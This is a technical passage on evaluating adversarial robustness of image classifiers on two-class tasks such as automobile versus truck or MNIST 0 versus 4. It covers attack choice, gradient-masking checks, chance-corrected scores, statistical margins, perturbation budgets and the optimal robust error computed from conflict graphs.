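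Yadav and colleagues attacked their class pairs with fixed-step PGD and with APGD-CE, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. They call APGD-CE AutoAttack, but it is only one of the four attacks in that suite. Taking the lower accuracy is also more lenient than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If PGD breaks images 1 and 2 and APGD-CE breaks images 2 and 3, their method counts two broken images, while AutoAttack's rule would count three.

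Such reduced suites are easy to run with existing software. AutoAttack's instructions, reproduced in *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describe a custom version in which the user lists the attacks to run, with APGD-CE and FAB as the example. Torchattacks, another attack library, runs APGD with cross-entropy loss by default, which works with two classes, although its DLR option does not. Both tools require one logit per class, so an experimenter whose model outputs a single score $s$ can supply the logits 0 and $s$.

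A reduced suite of attacks may be good enough for conventional models. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues removed parts of AutoAttack and tested the rest on four leading robust models. Shorter sequences often gave results comparable to the full one. But varied attacks are most valuable against unusual models with misleading gradients, and the four tested probably include few of those.

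### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking can occur even with only two classes, and one cause is rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the other class's by about 17. Part of the cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, and at larger gaps all of it does.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a ten-class CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the same attack much more effective. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) likewise found that reducing rounding errors made gradient-based attacks more accurate. Counting zeros in the gradient and rerunning the attack with rescaled logits are checks that take little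 compute for any pair of classes.

Another check is to attack without gradients. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It draws a list $\Delta$ of random signs, +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and computes

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta,\,y)-L(x-\alpha\Delta,\,y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta$$

for a small $\alpha$. The fraction approximates the effect on the loss of moving all the pixels at once. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ recovers the slope for pixel $i$, plus noise from every other pixel. The noise has random signs and averages out over many draws. A single draw is very noisy, since an MNIST image has 783 other pixels.

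PGD uses the model's own gradients, so it should do at least as well as SPSA, which only estimates them. If SPSA finds more adversarial examples, the gradients PGD used were probably misleading. Yadav and colleagues found this in only one family of models, a type of random-feature classifier.

The opposite result is weaker evidence, because SPSA with too few draws could do worse than PGD even on a model that masks its gradients. SPSA on cross-entropy can also miss the rounding problem, since a loss that rounds to zero at both query points gives a gradient estimate of zero. Using the gap between the logits as the loss avoids this.

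The curve of robust accuracy against ε can also reveal a failed attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, and a rise in measured accuracy means the attack failed at the larger budget. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) used the single-step fast gradient sign method at budgets up to 0.3, and some of its CIFAR-10 curves climbed back towards chance at the largest budgets. Chance is 50% with two classes, so the rebound can be large. A model that scores 5% at ε = 0.1 and 45% at ε = 0.3 has a true robust accuracy of at most 5% at both.

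With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ budget of 0.5, robust accuracy on a balanced pair cannot exceed 50%. An attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier must give that grey image a single label. If a study reports a higher figure at this budget, its attack missed some adversarial examples.

### What 50% means

At every budget, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on automobile versus truck and 10% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

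A model that uses the image has no such floor, because the attacker chooses each perturbation knowing the true label. One MNIST model in AutoAttack's published results had 98.86% clean accuracy and an originally reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, but it scored 0.00% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3.

Always giving the same answer scores 50% on a balanced pair, so robust accuracy below 50% is worse than ignoring the image. The 3-bit model that Galloway and colleagues trained on the digits 3 and 7 had 97.0% clean accuracy but only 18.8% under attack. If every image were attacked this way, always answering "7" would be more accurate than using the model. On a ten-class task, 18.8% would still beat a constant answer.

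Swapping a model's two answers turns a clean accuracy of 40% into 60%, but it would not help against an attacker, who can attack the swapped model. The swapped 3-bit model would be right on only 3% of unperturbed images, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 3%.

To put tasks with different numbers of classes on one scale, one can subtract the score of a constant classifier and divide by the room left above it. For accuracy $A$ on $K$ balanced classes,

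$$S=\frac{A-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

| Robust accuracy | S with two classes | S with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.11 |

Accuracies on tasks with different numbers of classes can be compared by rescaling them so that chance gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. With $K$ balanced classes, the rescaled score is $(\text{accuracy} - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$. Accuracies of 75% on a pair and 55% on ten classes both give 0.5. The 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached on ten-class CIFAR-10 gives 0.40, the same as 70% on a pair. For an unbalanced task, the share of the largest class replaces $1/K$. On dog versus the other nine classes, that share is 90%, so a robust accuracy of 95% gives 0.5.

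For clean accuracy, the corrected score $S$ is commonly interpreted as the share of images the model can classify, assuming it picks a class at random for the rest. This interpretation fails under attack because the model misclassifies every image the attacker can break, rather than only about half of them. $S$ then shows only how far the model's accuracy is above or below that of always answering with the same class.

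Two classes are easier to classify than ten. Carlini writes in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that ranking defences by scores from different settings is like preferring a simple network with 99% accuracy on MNIST to a more advanced one with 95% on CIFAR.

Kunhardt and colleagues used another normalization in comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10. They divided accuracy under attack, $f(\varepsilon)$, by accuracy at the starting budget $\varepsilon_0$, and averaged over a range of budgets:

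$$R=\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon_0=0$, this is the average fraction of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. They used it to compare datasets with different clean accuracies and the same number of classes, which is sensible. It does not correct for chance, so a constant classifier, which keeps all of its accuracy, gets a perfect $R$ of 1. A model that falls from 100% to 50% keeps half of its accuracy with either two or ten classes, although 50% is level with a constant answer on two classes and 40 points above one on ten.

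Kunhardt and colleagues warn that $R$ would be misleading for comparing a two-class task with a ten-class one. For such comparisons they suggest d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well an observer separates signals from noise. They didn't need it in their own experiments because every task had ten classes.

### Small test sets

Keeping two classes also shrinks the test set. If a model's robust accuracy is $p$ on $n$ randomly drawn test images, the usual 95% interval is

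$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is ±1.3 percentage points on the 2,000 automobile and truck images and ±0.6 on the 10,000 images of the full CIFAR-10 test set. Correcting for chance widens the difference, because it divides the margin by 0.5 for a pair and by 0.9 for ten classes. The margins for $S$ are ±0.026 and ±0.0065, a fourfold difference.

The formula works poorly when failures are rare, as they can be on 0 versus 4 at small budgets. If 10 of the 1,962 test images fail, the expected number of failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18.

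When two models are tested on the same images, only the images on which exactly one is robust help to rank them. Suppose one model is robust on 90% of the 2,000 images and the other on 91%, a difference of 20 images. If exactly one model is robust on 100 images, split 40 to 60, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.0 percentage points, so the evidence for the better model is borderline. If there are 300 such images, split 140 to 160, the interval is about ±1.7 points and the ranking could easily be due to chance. Few readers can do this calculation, because it requires results for individual images.

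Chance also makes pairs look more different than they are. If all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs had a true robust accuracy of 90%, the highest and lowest measured scores would still differ by about 3 points on average.

These intervals account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights can also change the score, which is why Kunhardt and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of dataset and design. Using more test images or training runs does not correct for a weak attack.

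## How large a perturbation to allow

A robust accuracy of 90% on automobile versus truck could be excellent or trivial, depending on the perturbation budget. Most experimenters copy a budget from earlier work, usually a study of all ten classes. A more careful experimenter would consider when a change alters what the picture shows and how far apart the classes lie. By both criteria, the budget for a class pair can be at least as large as the budget for the full dataset. But readers can infer little from a score at a larger budget about ten-class models tested at the usual one, so it is safest to report accuracy over a range of budgets.

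### The usual budgets

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their ten-class networks at these budgets and reported robust accuracies of 46% and 89%, respectively. A year later, Schmidt and colleagues used the same training method and tested a range of budgets up to the same two values.

The CIFAR-10 value, 8/255, is still in use. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on more efficient adversarial training, gives it as an example of a fixed training budget. The MNIST value, 0.3, is less standard. Yadav and colleagues trained networks on QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, at 24/255, or about 0.094, which is less than a third of 0.3. Their largest test budget on all ten digits was 55/255, or about 0.216, so none of their L∞ results on digits can be compared directly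 with a result at 0.3.

The conventional MNIST budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 of the 255 brightness steps, almost ten times the conventional CIFAR-10 budget. MNIST allows a budget this large because most of its pixels are close to black or white.

### Why a threshold undoes large changes on MNIST

Schmidt and colleagues analysed a rounding step for two-valued data, and MNIST is nearly two-valued because most of its pixels are close to 0 or 1. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, an attacker at ε = 0.3 could raise a blank pixel only to 0.3 and lower a full-ink pixel only to 0.7, so rounding at 0.5 would restore the original image. The same would be true for any ε below 0.5 and any choice of digits.

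Rounding pixel values to 0 or 1 doesn't help with photographs. If a CIFAR-10 pixel has a brightness of 0.52, a change of 8/255 is enough to move it below the 0.5 threshold. Rounding would also destroy most of the picture.

Schmidt and colleagues tried a softer version on real digits. They replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed filters,

$$\max(0,\;x-\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\;1-x-\tau)$$

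where $x$ is a pixel value and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\tau=0.1$, a blank pixel still gives exactly 0 in the first filter after an attacker raises it by up to 0.1. A full-ink pixel still gives 0 in the second after an attacker lowers it by the same amount. Each pixel's change still gets through the other filter, so the protection is only partial. Even so, a network with these filters and no adversarial training was nearly as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best defences of the time. On CIFAR-10 the filters made no significant difference.

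Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST. If they are right, a high score on 0 versus 4 at a budget of 0.3 may result more from the black-and-white pixels than from the training method. The score would then be poor evidence that the method works on automobile versus truck.

### Converting between norms and image sizes

A budget stated in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other, but one can work out how the two overlap.

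An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε makes the longest possible change by moving every pixel value by ε. With $d$ pixel values, the L2 length of that change is

$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

On CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, a budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74. On MNIST, where $d$ is 784, a budget of 0.3 allows a length of up to 8.4. A digit drawn with 100 pixels of full ink has a length of 10, so the largest allowed perturbation on MNIST is nearly as long as the digit.

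On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 1.74 allows every change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and it also lets the attacker move a single value all the way from 0 to 1. A model's robust accuracy at L2 1.74 therefore can't exceed its robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255. In practice, L2 budgets are smaller. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. That budget covers all L∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, which is about 2.3/255.

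Image size also matters, because some two-class studies shrink their images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* by replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels. Copying a change from the small image into the blocks multiplies its L2 length by $b$. They proved that the equivalent perturbation budget grows by the same factor. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at $\varepsilon$ with some probability, every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at $b\varepsilon$ with at least that probability, and the reverse also holds.

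The reverse direction works because a classifier can average each block back down to one pixel. Averaging shrinks the L2 length of any change by at least a factor of $b$, so a perturbation of length $b\varepsilon$ on the large image becomes one of length at most $\varepsilon$ on the small image. For example, an L2 budget of 2 on 28 by 28 digits corresponds to 4 on 56 by 56 digits. An L∞ budget stays the same, because copying a pixel doesn't affect the size of the largest change.

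Their adversarially trained networks followed this rule. The curve of vulnerability against ε doubled in width when the images grew from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112. Ordinarily trained networks did not follow it and became easier to attack as the images grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

Scaling by the number of pixel values does not convert an MNIST budget into a CIFAR-10 budget. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 by 56 has 3,136 pixel values, almost the same number as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. In tests by Paiton and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 1.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, while an ordinary MNIST network needed a budget of 2 to fall to 1.8%. A budget for automobile versus truck therefore has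 to come from CIFAR-10 images rather than from rescaling one for 0 versus 4.

### Changes that alter what the picture shows

With a large perturbation budget on MNIST, it is less safe to assume that no allowed change alters the true label. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can fade the strokes of a 0 from 1 to 0.6 and draw a 4 on the blank pixels at 0.4. The two digits are then almost equally dark, and a person could reasonably read the image as either.

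In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues attacked models by making small changes to MNIST digits that altered the label people gave but not the model's answer. Some of the models they fooled were provably robust to changes of that size.

Robust accuracy counts these cases as successes because the model still returns the original label, even though a person would say that label is now wrong. The rounding classifier has this fault at any budget below 0.5, because it restores the original digit whatever the perturbed image looks like. Raising the budget on 0 versus 4 can therefore favor a model that keeps the original label when the label should change.

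On CIFAR-10, nobody has found an L2 length at which images become ambiguous. Paiton and colleagues looked at perturbed images from their adversarially trained network. A change of length 1.12 gave a ship wheel-like features, and it could pass for a car at first glance, while a change of length 1.2 left a horse clearly recognisable. The direction of a change matters as much as its length, so any fixed budget will be too large for some images and needlessly small for others. The researchers judged only a few examples themselves, and a proper estimate would need many images and viewers.

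A perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, which is longer than the change to the ship, at 1.12. The budget still rules out that change, because drawing wheels takes large changes to a few pixels. A change of the same length would fit the budget if it were spread evenly over all 3,072 values, since each would move by only about 5/255.

Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, gives a reason not to substitute a robust model for human viewers. He generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between two categories. Four robust classifiers predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. The design explains part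 of the gap, since two classifiers that disagree can't both match a person's answer. On images generated to make other models disagree, the four classifiers did better than chance but still worse than the human majority.

With fewer classes, a perturbation is less likely to change which label is correct. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the budget must be too small to turn a ship into any of the other nine. In ship versus horse, the other label becomes correct only if the perturbation makes the ship look like a horse. If the ship looks like an automobile instead, neither label is correct, and the experimenter has to decide whether to keep such images in the test.

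### Distance between the classes

A budget can also be too large in a way that needs no human judgement. Take two images from different classes, $x$ and $x'$, at a distance $D$ from each other. The image halfway between them,

$$m=\tfrac12(x+x')$$

is at a distance of $D/2$ from both. Once ε reaches $D/2$, an attacker can turn either image into $m$. A classifier must give $m$ a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two. The images *conflict*, and enough conflicts force errors on every classifier, however well trained.

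*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), a paper on defending image networks, includes this limit in its definition of an adversarial change, which must be smaller than half the distance between the classes. Applying the definition to a real dataset requires measuring that distance.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between the closest two training images with different labels in each dataset, and between the closest test and training images with different labels.

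| Dataset | Closest training images | Half that distance | Closest test and training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.220 | 0.031 (8/255) |

At the usual budgets, no two training images of different classes in either dataset can be perturbed into the same image. Such overlaps therefore can't explain why CIFAR-10 networks lose so much accuracy at 8/255, and a classifier that is robust on all the training images exists. It may still be hard to learn one that is also robust on new images.

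These distances are lower limits for any single pair of classes. The closest images from different classes in CIFAR-10 could belong to any of the 45 pairs, so the closest automobile and truck are at least 0.212 apart. Automobile and truck images therefore don't conflict at any budget below 27/255, and the true limit for this pair may be higher. Similarly, no MNIST training images of 0 and 4 conflict at a budget below 0.369.

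A large L∞ distance between two images doesn't show that they look different to a person, because it measures only the difference in the pixel value that differs most. Two digits are 0.737 apart if one pixel differs by that much, even if all the others are identical. Distances between black-and-white digits tend to be large because different digits nearly always have some pixel that is inked in one and blank in the other.

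The measured distance also depends on the number of images. Adding images can reduce the distance between the closest two but never increase it, so an experiment with 500 images per class will tend to find a larger separation than one with 5,000 per class of the same classes.

No two images can be more than 1 apart in the L∞ norm, so every pair of images conflicts once ε reaches 0.5. At that point an attacker can turn every image into the same grey, and no classifier can beat a constant one. Low-contrast photographs can be erased with a much smaller ε. If all the values in an image lie between 0.4 and 0.7, ε = 0.15 is enough to flatten it to a uniform 0.55.

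### The case against one budget for every image

The closest two images limit the perturbation size for the whole dataset, although most images would allow a much larger one. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that a single radius is the wrong way to define robustness.

Their example has four equally likely points in a plane. On the left, a class 0 point is at height 0.9 and a class 1 point is at height 1.1. On the right, the class 0 point is also at height 0.9, but the class 1 point is at height 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 classifies all four correctly and is robust at any radius up to 0.1. But on the right it passes within 0.1 of the lower point, when a boundary midway between the two points there could have left a margin of 0.55 on both sides.

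A fixed perturbation budget of 0.1 is too small to favor the better boundary. A budget of 0.3 is large enough, but then no classifier can be robust at both of the points on the left, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

The damage from a slightly excessive budget can be worse than that. Chowdhury and Urner show that even when the classes are fully separated, a budget just above the safe limit can make the most robust classifier and the most accurate classifier disagree on half the data. They constructed this worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs behave this way. But they also prove that if only 2% of the data lies within the allowed distance of the most accurate classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier's clean error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the lowest possible rate. The theorem is hard to apply to automobile versus truck because nobody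 knows where that boundary lies.

Their alternative gives each training image its own radius. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to the nearest image with a different label. The radius is

$$r(x)=c\,\rho(x),\qquad c\le\tfrac12$$

If two images with different labels are a distance $D$ apart, each then gets a radius of at most $D/2$, so the regions around them never overlap. In the four-point example with $c=\tfrac12$, the two points on the left each get a radius of 0.1 and the two on the right each get 0.55.

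Removing classes can only increase these radii. In the ten-class dataset, $\rho(x)$ for an automobile is the distance to the nearest image in any of the other nine classes. In the automobile versus truck task, it is the distance to the nearest truck, even if an image of a ship is closer.

Per-image radii make studies harder to compare. One mislabelled training image can shrink the radii of all its neighbours, and two experimenters who use different subsets of the same pair will test at different radii. Chowdhury and Urner illustrated their method on small synthetic datasets, so its value for real photographs has not yet been shown. An automobile perturbed by half the distance to the nearest truck may also no longer look like an automobile.

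### Testing a range of budgets

An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by plotting robust accuracy over many budgets. Readers can then pick the budget that matters to them. The curve is especially useful when accuracy falls steeply. Shafahi and colleagues found that their adversarially trained MNIST networks went abruptly from highly robust to highly vulnerable as ε passed a critical value. Near such a drop, two similar models can get very different scores at one budget and nearly the same score at a slightly different one.

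Testing at several budgets can also expose a defective model. Teymourian and colleagues studied networks trained on single-step attacks of one fixed size. Some learn to resist changes of about that size but remain vulnerable to smaller ones. In their example, accuracy under the single-step attack was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. The network isn't robust at 6/255 either, since that budget includes the smaller changes. PGD can expose the same fault at a single budget because it can stop at any point inside that budget, and accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero.

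Yadav and colleagues tested a range of budgets on both class pairs and ten-class tasks, but the ranges differ.

| Setting | Class pairs | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest L∞ test budget | 20/255 | 55/255 |
| Largest L2 test budget | 8 | 6 |
| Network training budget, Fashion-MNIST | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Network training budget, KMNIST | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Network training budget, QMNIST | 24/255 | 24/255 |

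(KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.)

The L∞ range is shorter for pairs than for ten classes, and the L2 range is longer. On a 28 by 28 image, the largest L∞ budget for pairs, 20/255, allows an L2 change of at most 2.2. The largest L2 budget for pairs, 8, covers every L∞ change up to 8/28, or about 73/255. The largest L2 attack on a pair was therefore much more demanding than the largest L∞ attack. On ten classes the two limits nearly match, since an L∞ budget of 55/255 allows an L2 change of at most 6.04.

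The training budgets make the pair results harder to use. The QMNIST pair networks trained at 24/255, above the largest L∞ budget used to test pairs, so the tests didn't reach the perturbation sizes at which one would expect these networks to start failing. On Fashion-MNIST, the pair networks trained at a budget 50% larger than the ten-class networks did. If a pair network is more robust at 12/255, the reason could be that it has eight fewer classes or that its training budget was larger.

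The median size of the smallest change that fools the model is an awkward summary for a two-class task, though some studies report it instead of a curve. When it is taken over all test images, with errors counted as zero, it is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, the same as always giving one answer. The budget at which robust accuracy falls to 75% is more useful because it is halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

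### Whether a pair needs a larger budget

A larger budget is often sensible when the aim is to compare models on the pair. Separating two classes is easier than separating ten, so a budget that challenges a ten-class model may barely lower a pair model's accuracy. Suppose two models score 99.0% and 99.5% on 0 versus 4, failing on about 20 and 10 of the 1,962 test images. If no image defeats both, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.55 percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which is better. At a larger budget, the same models might differ by 20 points.

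Some budgets separate models widely on a pair. On one Fashion-MNIST pair at 20/255, Yadav and colleagues found a gap of 70 percentage points between a kernel machine and a fully connected network. But a budget can be too large. Once both models fall to around 50% accuracy, neither is worth using, and their ranking only shows which one fails more slowly. Accuracy has less room to fall before that point than on ten classes, where a constant answer scores only 10%.

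If the aim is to learn about ten-class models, the two-class test has to use the same perturbation budget as the ten-class test. The budget describes the attacker's strength, which doesn't depend on the number of classes. A pair score at 16/255 and a ten-class score at 8/255 differ in both the task and the attack, and no correction for chance can separate the two effects. The budget also has to stay the same when it stands for changes that people wouldn't notice, since what people can see in an image doesn't depend on the number of labels.

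For automobile versus truck, a reasonable L∞ range is 0 to 27/255, including 8/255. No training images of the two classes conflict below 27/255, though some changes near that size may well alter what a person sees. For 0 versus 4, the range could go up to 0.3 and include 0.1. Training images still don't conflict at budgets from 0.3 to 0.369, but if a model scores high there, people would need to check that the zeros still look like zeros.

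## The lowest error any classifier can reach on a class pair

Two training images of different classes conflict once the perturbation budget reaches half the distance between them, and every classifier then fails on at least one of the two. All the conflicts in a class pair together determine exactly how many errors the best possible classifier makes on those images. No classifier of any kind can have a lower error there than this *optimal robust error*. Computing it doesn't require running an attack, so gradient masking can't distort it.

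### Drawing the conflicts as a graph

We can build a graph from $n$ automobiles and $n$ trucks in the training set by choosing a norm and a budget ε, then drawing a line between every automobile and truck that are at most 2ε apart. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *conflict graph*. No line joins two images of the same class, since a classifier can give both the same answer without making an error. The graph is therefore *bipartite*, meaning that it has two sides, here automobiles and trucks, and every line runs from one side to the other.

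Suppose there are four images per class, with these invented L2 distances:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| A2 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| A3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| A4 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

At ε = 3, every pair at a distance of 6 or less is a conflict. There are four: A1–T1, A1–T2, A2–T2 and A3–T2. They involve five of the eight images, but a classifier that gets only A1 and T2 wrong can get the other six right.

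### Why the largest matching gives the exact floor

A *matching* is a set of lines in which no two share an image. A1–T1 and A2–T2 form a matching of size 2. The example has no matching of size 3, because every line ends at A1 or T2. If $m$ is the size of the largest matching, then

$$\text{optimal robust error}=\frac{m}{2n}$$

In the example this is 2/8, or 25%, so no classifier can exceed 75% robust accuracy on these images. (For classes of unequal size, such as 0 and 4 in MNIST, the total number of images replaces $2n$.)

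The error can't be lower, because any classifier makes at least one error on each matched pair, and no image belongs to two pairs, so $m$ pairs give at least $m$ errors. Answering at random doesn't help. Both images in a pair can be changed into the same picture, and the probabilities of the two answers on that picture add up to 1, so the classifier still makes at least one error per pair on average.

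The other half of the proof uses König's theorem. In a bipartite graph, the largest matching is always the same size as the smallest set of images that touches every line. In the example, that set is A1 and T2. Once those $m$ images are set aside, no conflicts remain among the rest. A classifier can then answer "automobile" for any picture within ε of a remaining automobile, "truck" for any picture within ε of a remaining truck, and anything elsewhere. The two rules never clash, because a picture within ε of both a remaining automobile and a remaining truck would mean that those two images conflict. This classifier errs on at most $m$ images, so the floor can be reached.

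The lowest possible error rises in steps as the budget ε grows. In the example, it is zero below ε = 2.6, 12.5% from 2.6, 25% from 2.7, 37.5% from 3.3 and 50% from 3.5. It reaches 50% while some automobiles and trucks are still too far apart to conflict, because this requires only one matching that includes every image.

This argument depends on having two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more classes and gives an example with one image from each of three classes. Any two of the images conflict, but no single picture is within reach of all three. A classifier with fixed answers gets at most one of the three right, while one that answers at random can get each right half the time. With two classes, fixed answers can always reach the lowest possible error, and a computer can find the best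 ones efficiently.

The set of images to give up on is also useful for training. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) proposed *adversarial pruning*, which deletes the fewest training images needed to leave the two classes at least 2ε apart. Any classifier can then train on the remaining images. They expected the largest benefit for methods such as nearest neighbour, which labels a new image by looking up similar stored ones. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) worked out when such a classifier approaches the best possible one as the training set grows.

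### The floor as a transport cost

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had derived the floor two years earlier in a more general form. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Give each automobile a share $1/n$ of a load that must end up spread evenly over the trucks. Moving load costs nothing over a distance of up to 2ε and 1 per unit over anything longer. If $C_\varepsilon$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, then

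$$\text{optimal robust error}=\tfrac12\,(1-C_\varepsilon)$$

In the optimal transport plan, the $m$ matched automobiles add nothing to $C_\varepsilon$, and each of the others adds $1/n$. So $C_\varepsilon = 1-m/n$, and the formula again gives a lowest possible error of $m/(2n)$. In the example, half the automobiles are matched, so $C_\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25%.

The transport version also covers distributions with infinitely many images, where drawing the graph is impossible. At ε = 0 it gives the lowest error possible without an attacker. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of nearly the same theorem in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

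For two Gaussian clouds, the floor has a formula. Let the clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and noise of size σ in every value. The attacker's best strategy is to shift every example in a class by the same vector $z$, which brings the clouds closer together. The floor is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-z\|_2\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. A linear classifier reaches this floor. Under an L2 budget, the attacker shortens $\mu$ by ε, and the same classifier is best at every budget. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker shrinks each entry of $\mu$ by up to ε and wipes out the entries smaller than that, so the best classifier changes.

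For example, let $\mu$ have one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1, with σ = 1. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can erase all hundred weak entries, so the best classifier under attack ignores them, even though the best classifier without an attacker uses them.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best under attack | 15.9% | 18.4% |

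No classifier achieves both 7.9% and 18.4%. In this case, the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness comes from the data and the choice of norm, so better training can't remove it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal also used the formula to find the exact lowest error after $n$ training examples in the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues. The upper and lower bounds that Schmidt and colleagues found had differed by a factor of $\log d$.

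### Floors for real images

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed lower bounds on error for the classes labelled 3 and 7 in three datasets, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dress and sneaker in Fashion-MNIST, and cat and horse in CIFAR-10. They call the choice of classes arbitrary. They took 2,000 training images per class, measured the distance between each of the four million pairs of images from opposite classes, and found the largest matching with a standard routine.

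They also trained networks adversarially on each pair and attacked them with PGD on the same images. Where training converged, the networks' error was above the floor. For each pair, training stopped converging above a certain L2 budget. The table compares these budgets with those at which the floor rises above zero, which come from the 2021 paper and are based on larger samples of 5,000 images per class.

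| Pair | Floor leaves zero (L2) | Training stops converging above (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 v. 7 | About 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST dress v. sneaker | Below 4.6 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 cat v. horse | About 4.0 | 1.5 |

On the two greyscale datasets, training breaks down only after conflicts have appeared. On cat versus horse, it breaks down at less than half the budget where conflicts begin. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that at these budgets a large part of the data lies close to the decision boundary once perturbed. For cats and horses, conflicts between images can't be the cause, because a classifier with no errors on the training images exists at a budget of 1.5, though training didn't produce it. The true gap between the networks' error and the lowest possible error may be larger than the measured one, since a stronger attack than PGD could find more errors in the networks but can't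 raise the lowest possible error.

Raising the lowest possible error to 50% takes a much larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. The researchers infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. They are farther apart in L2 distance, but that doesn't make them easier to learn. Photographs differ in background, lighting and pose, so two images of cats can also be very far apart, and a new cat image may be no closer to the training images of cats than to those of horses.

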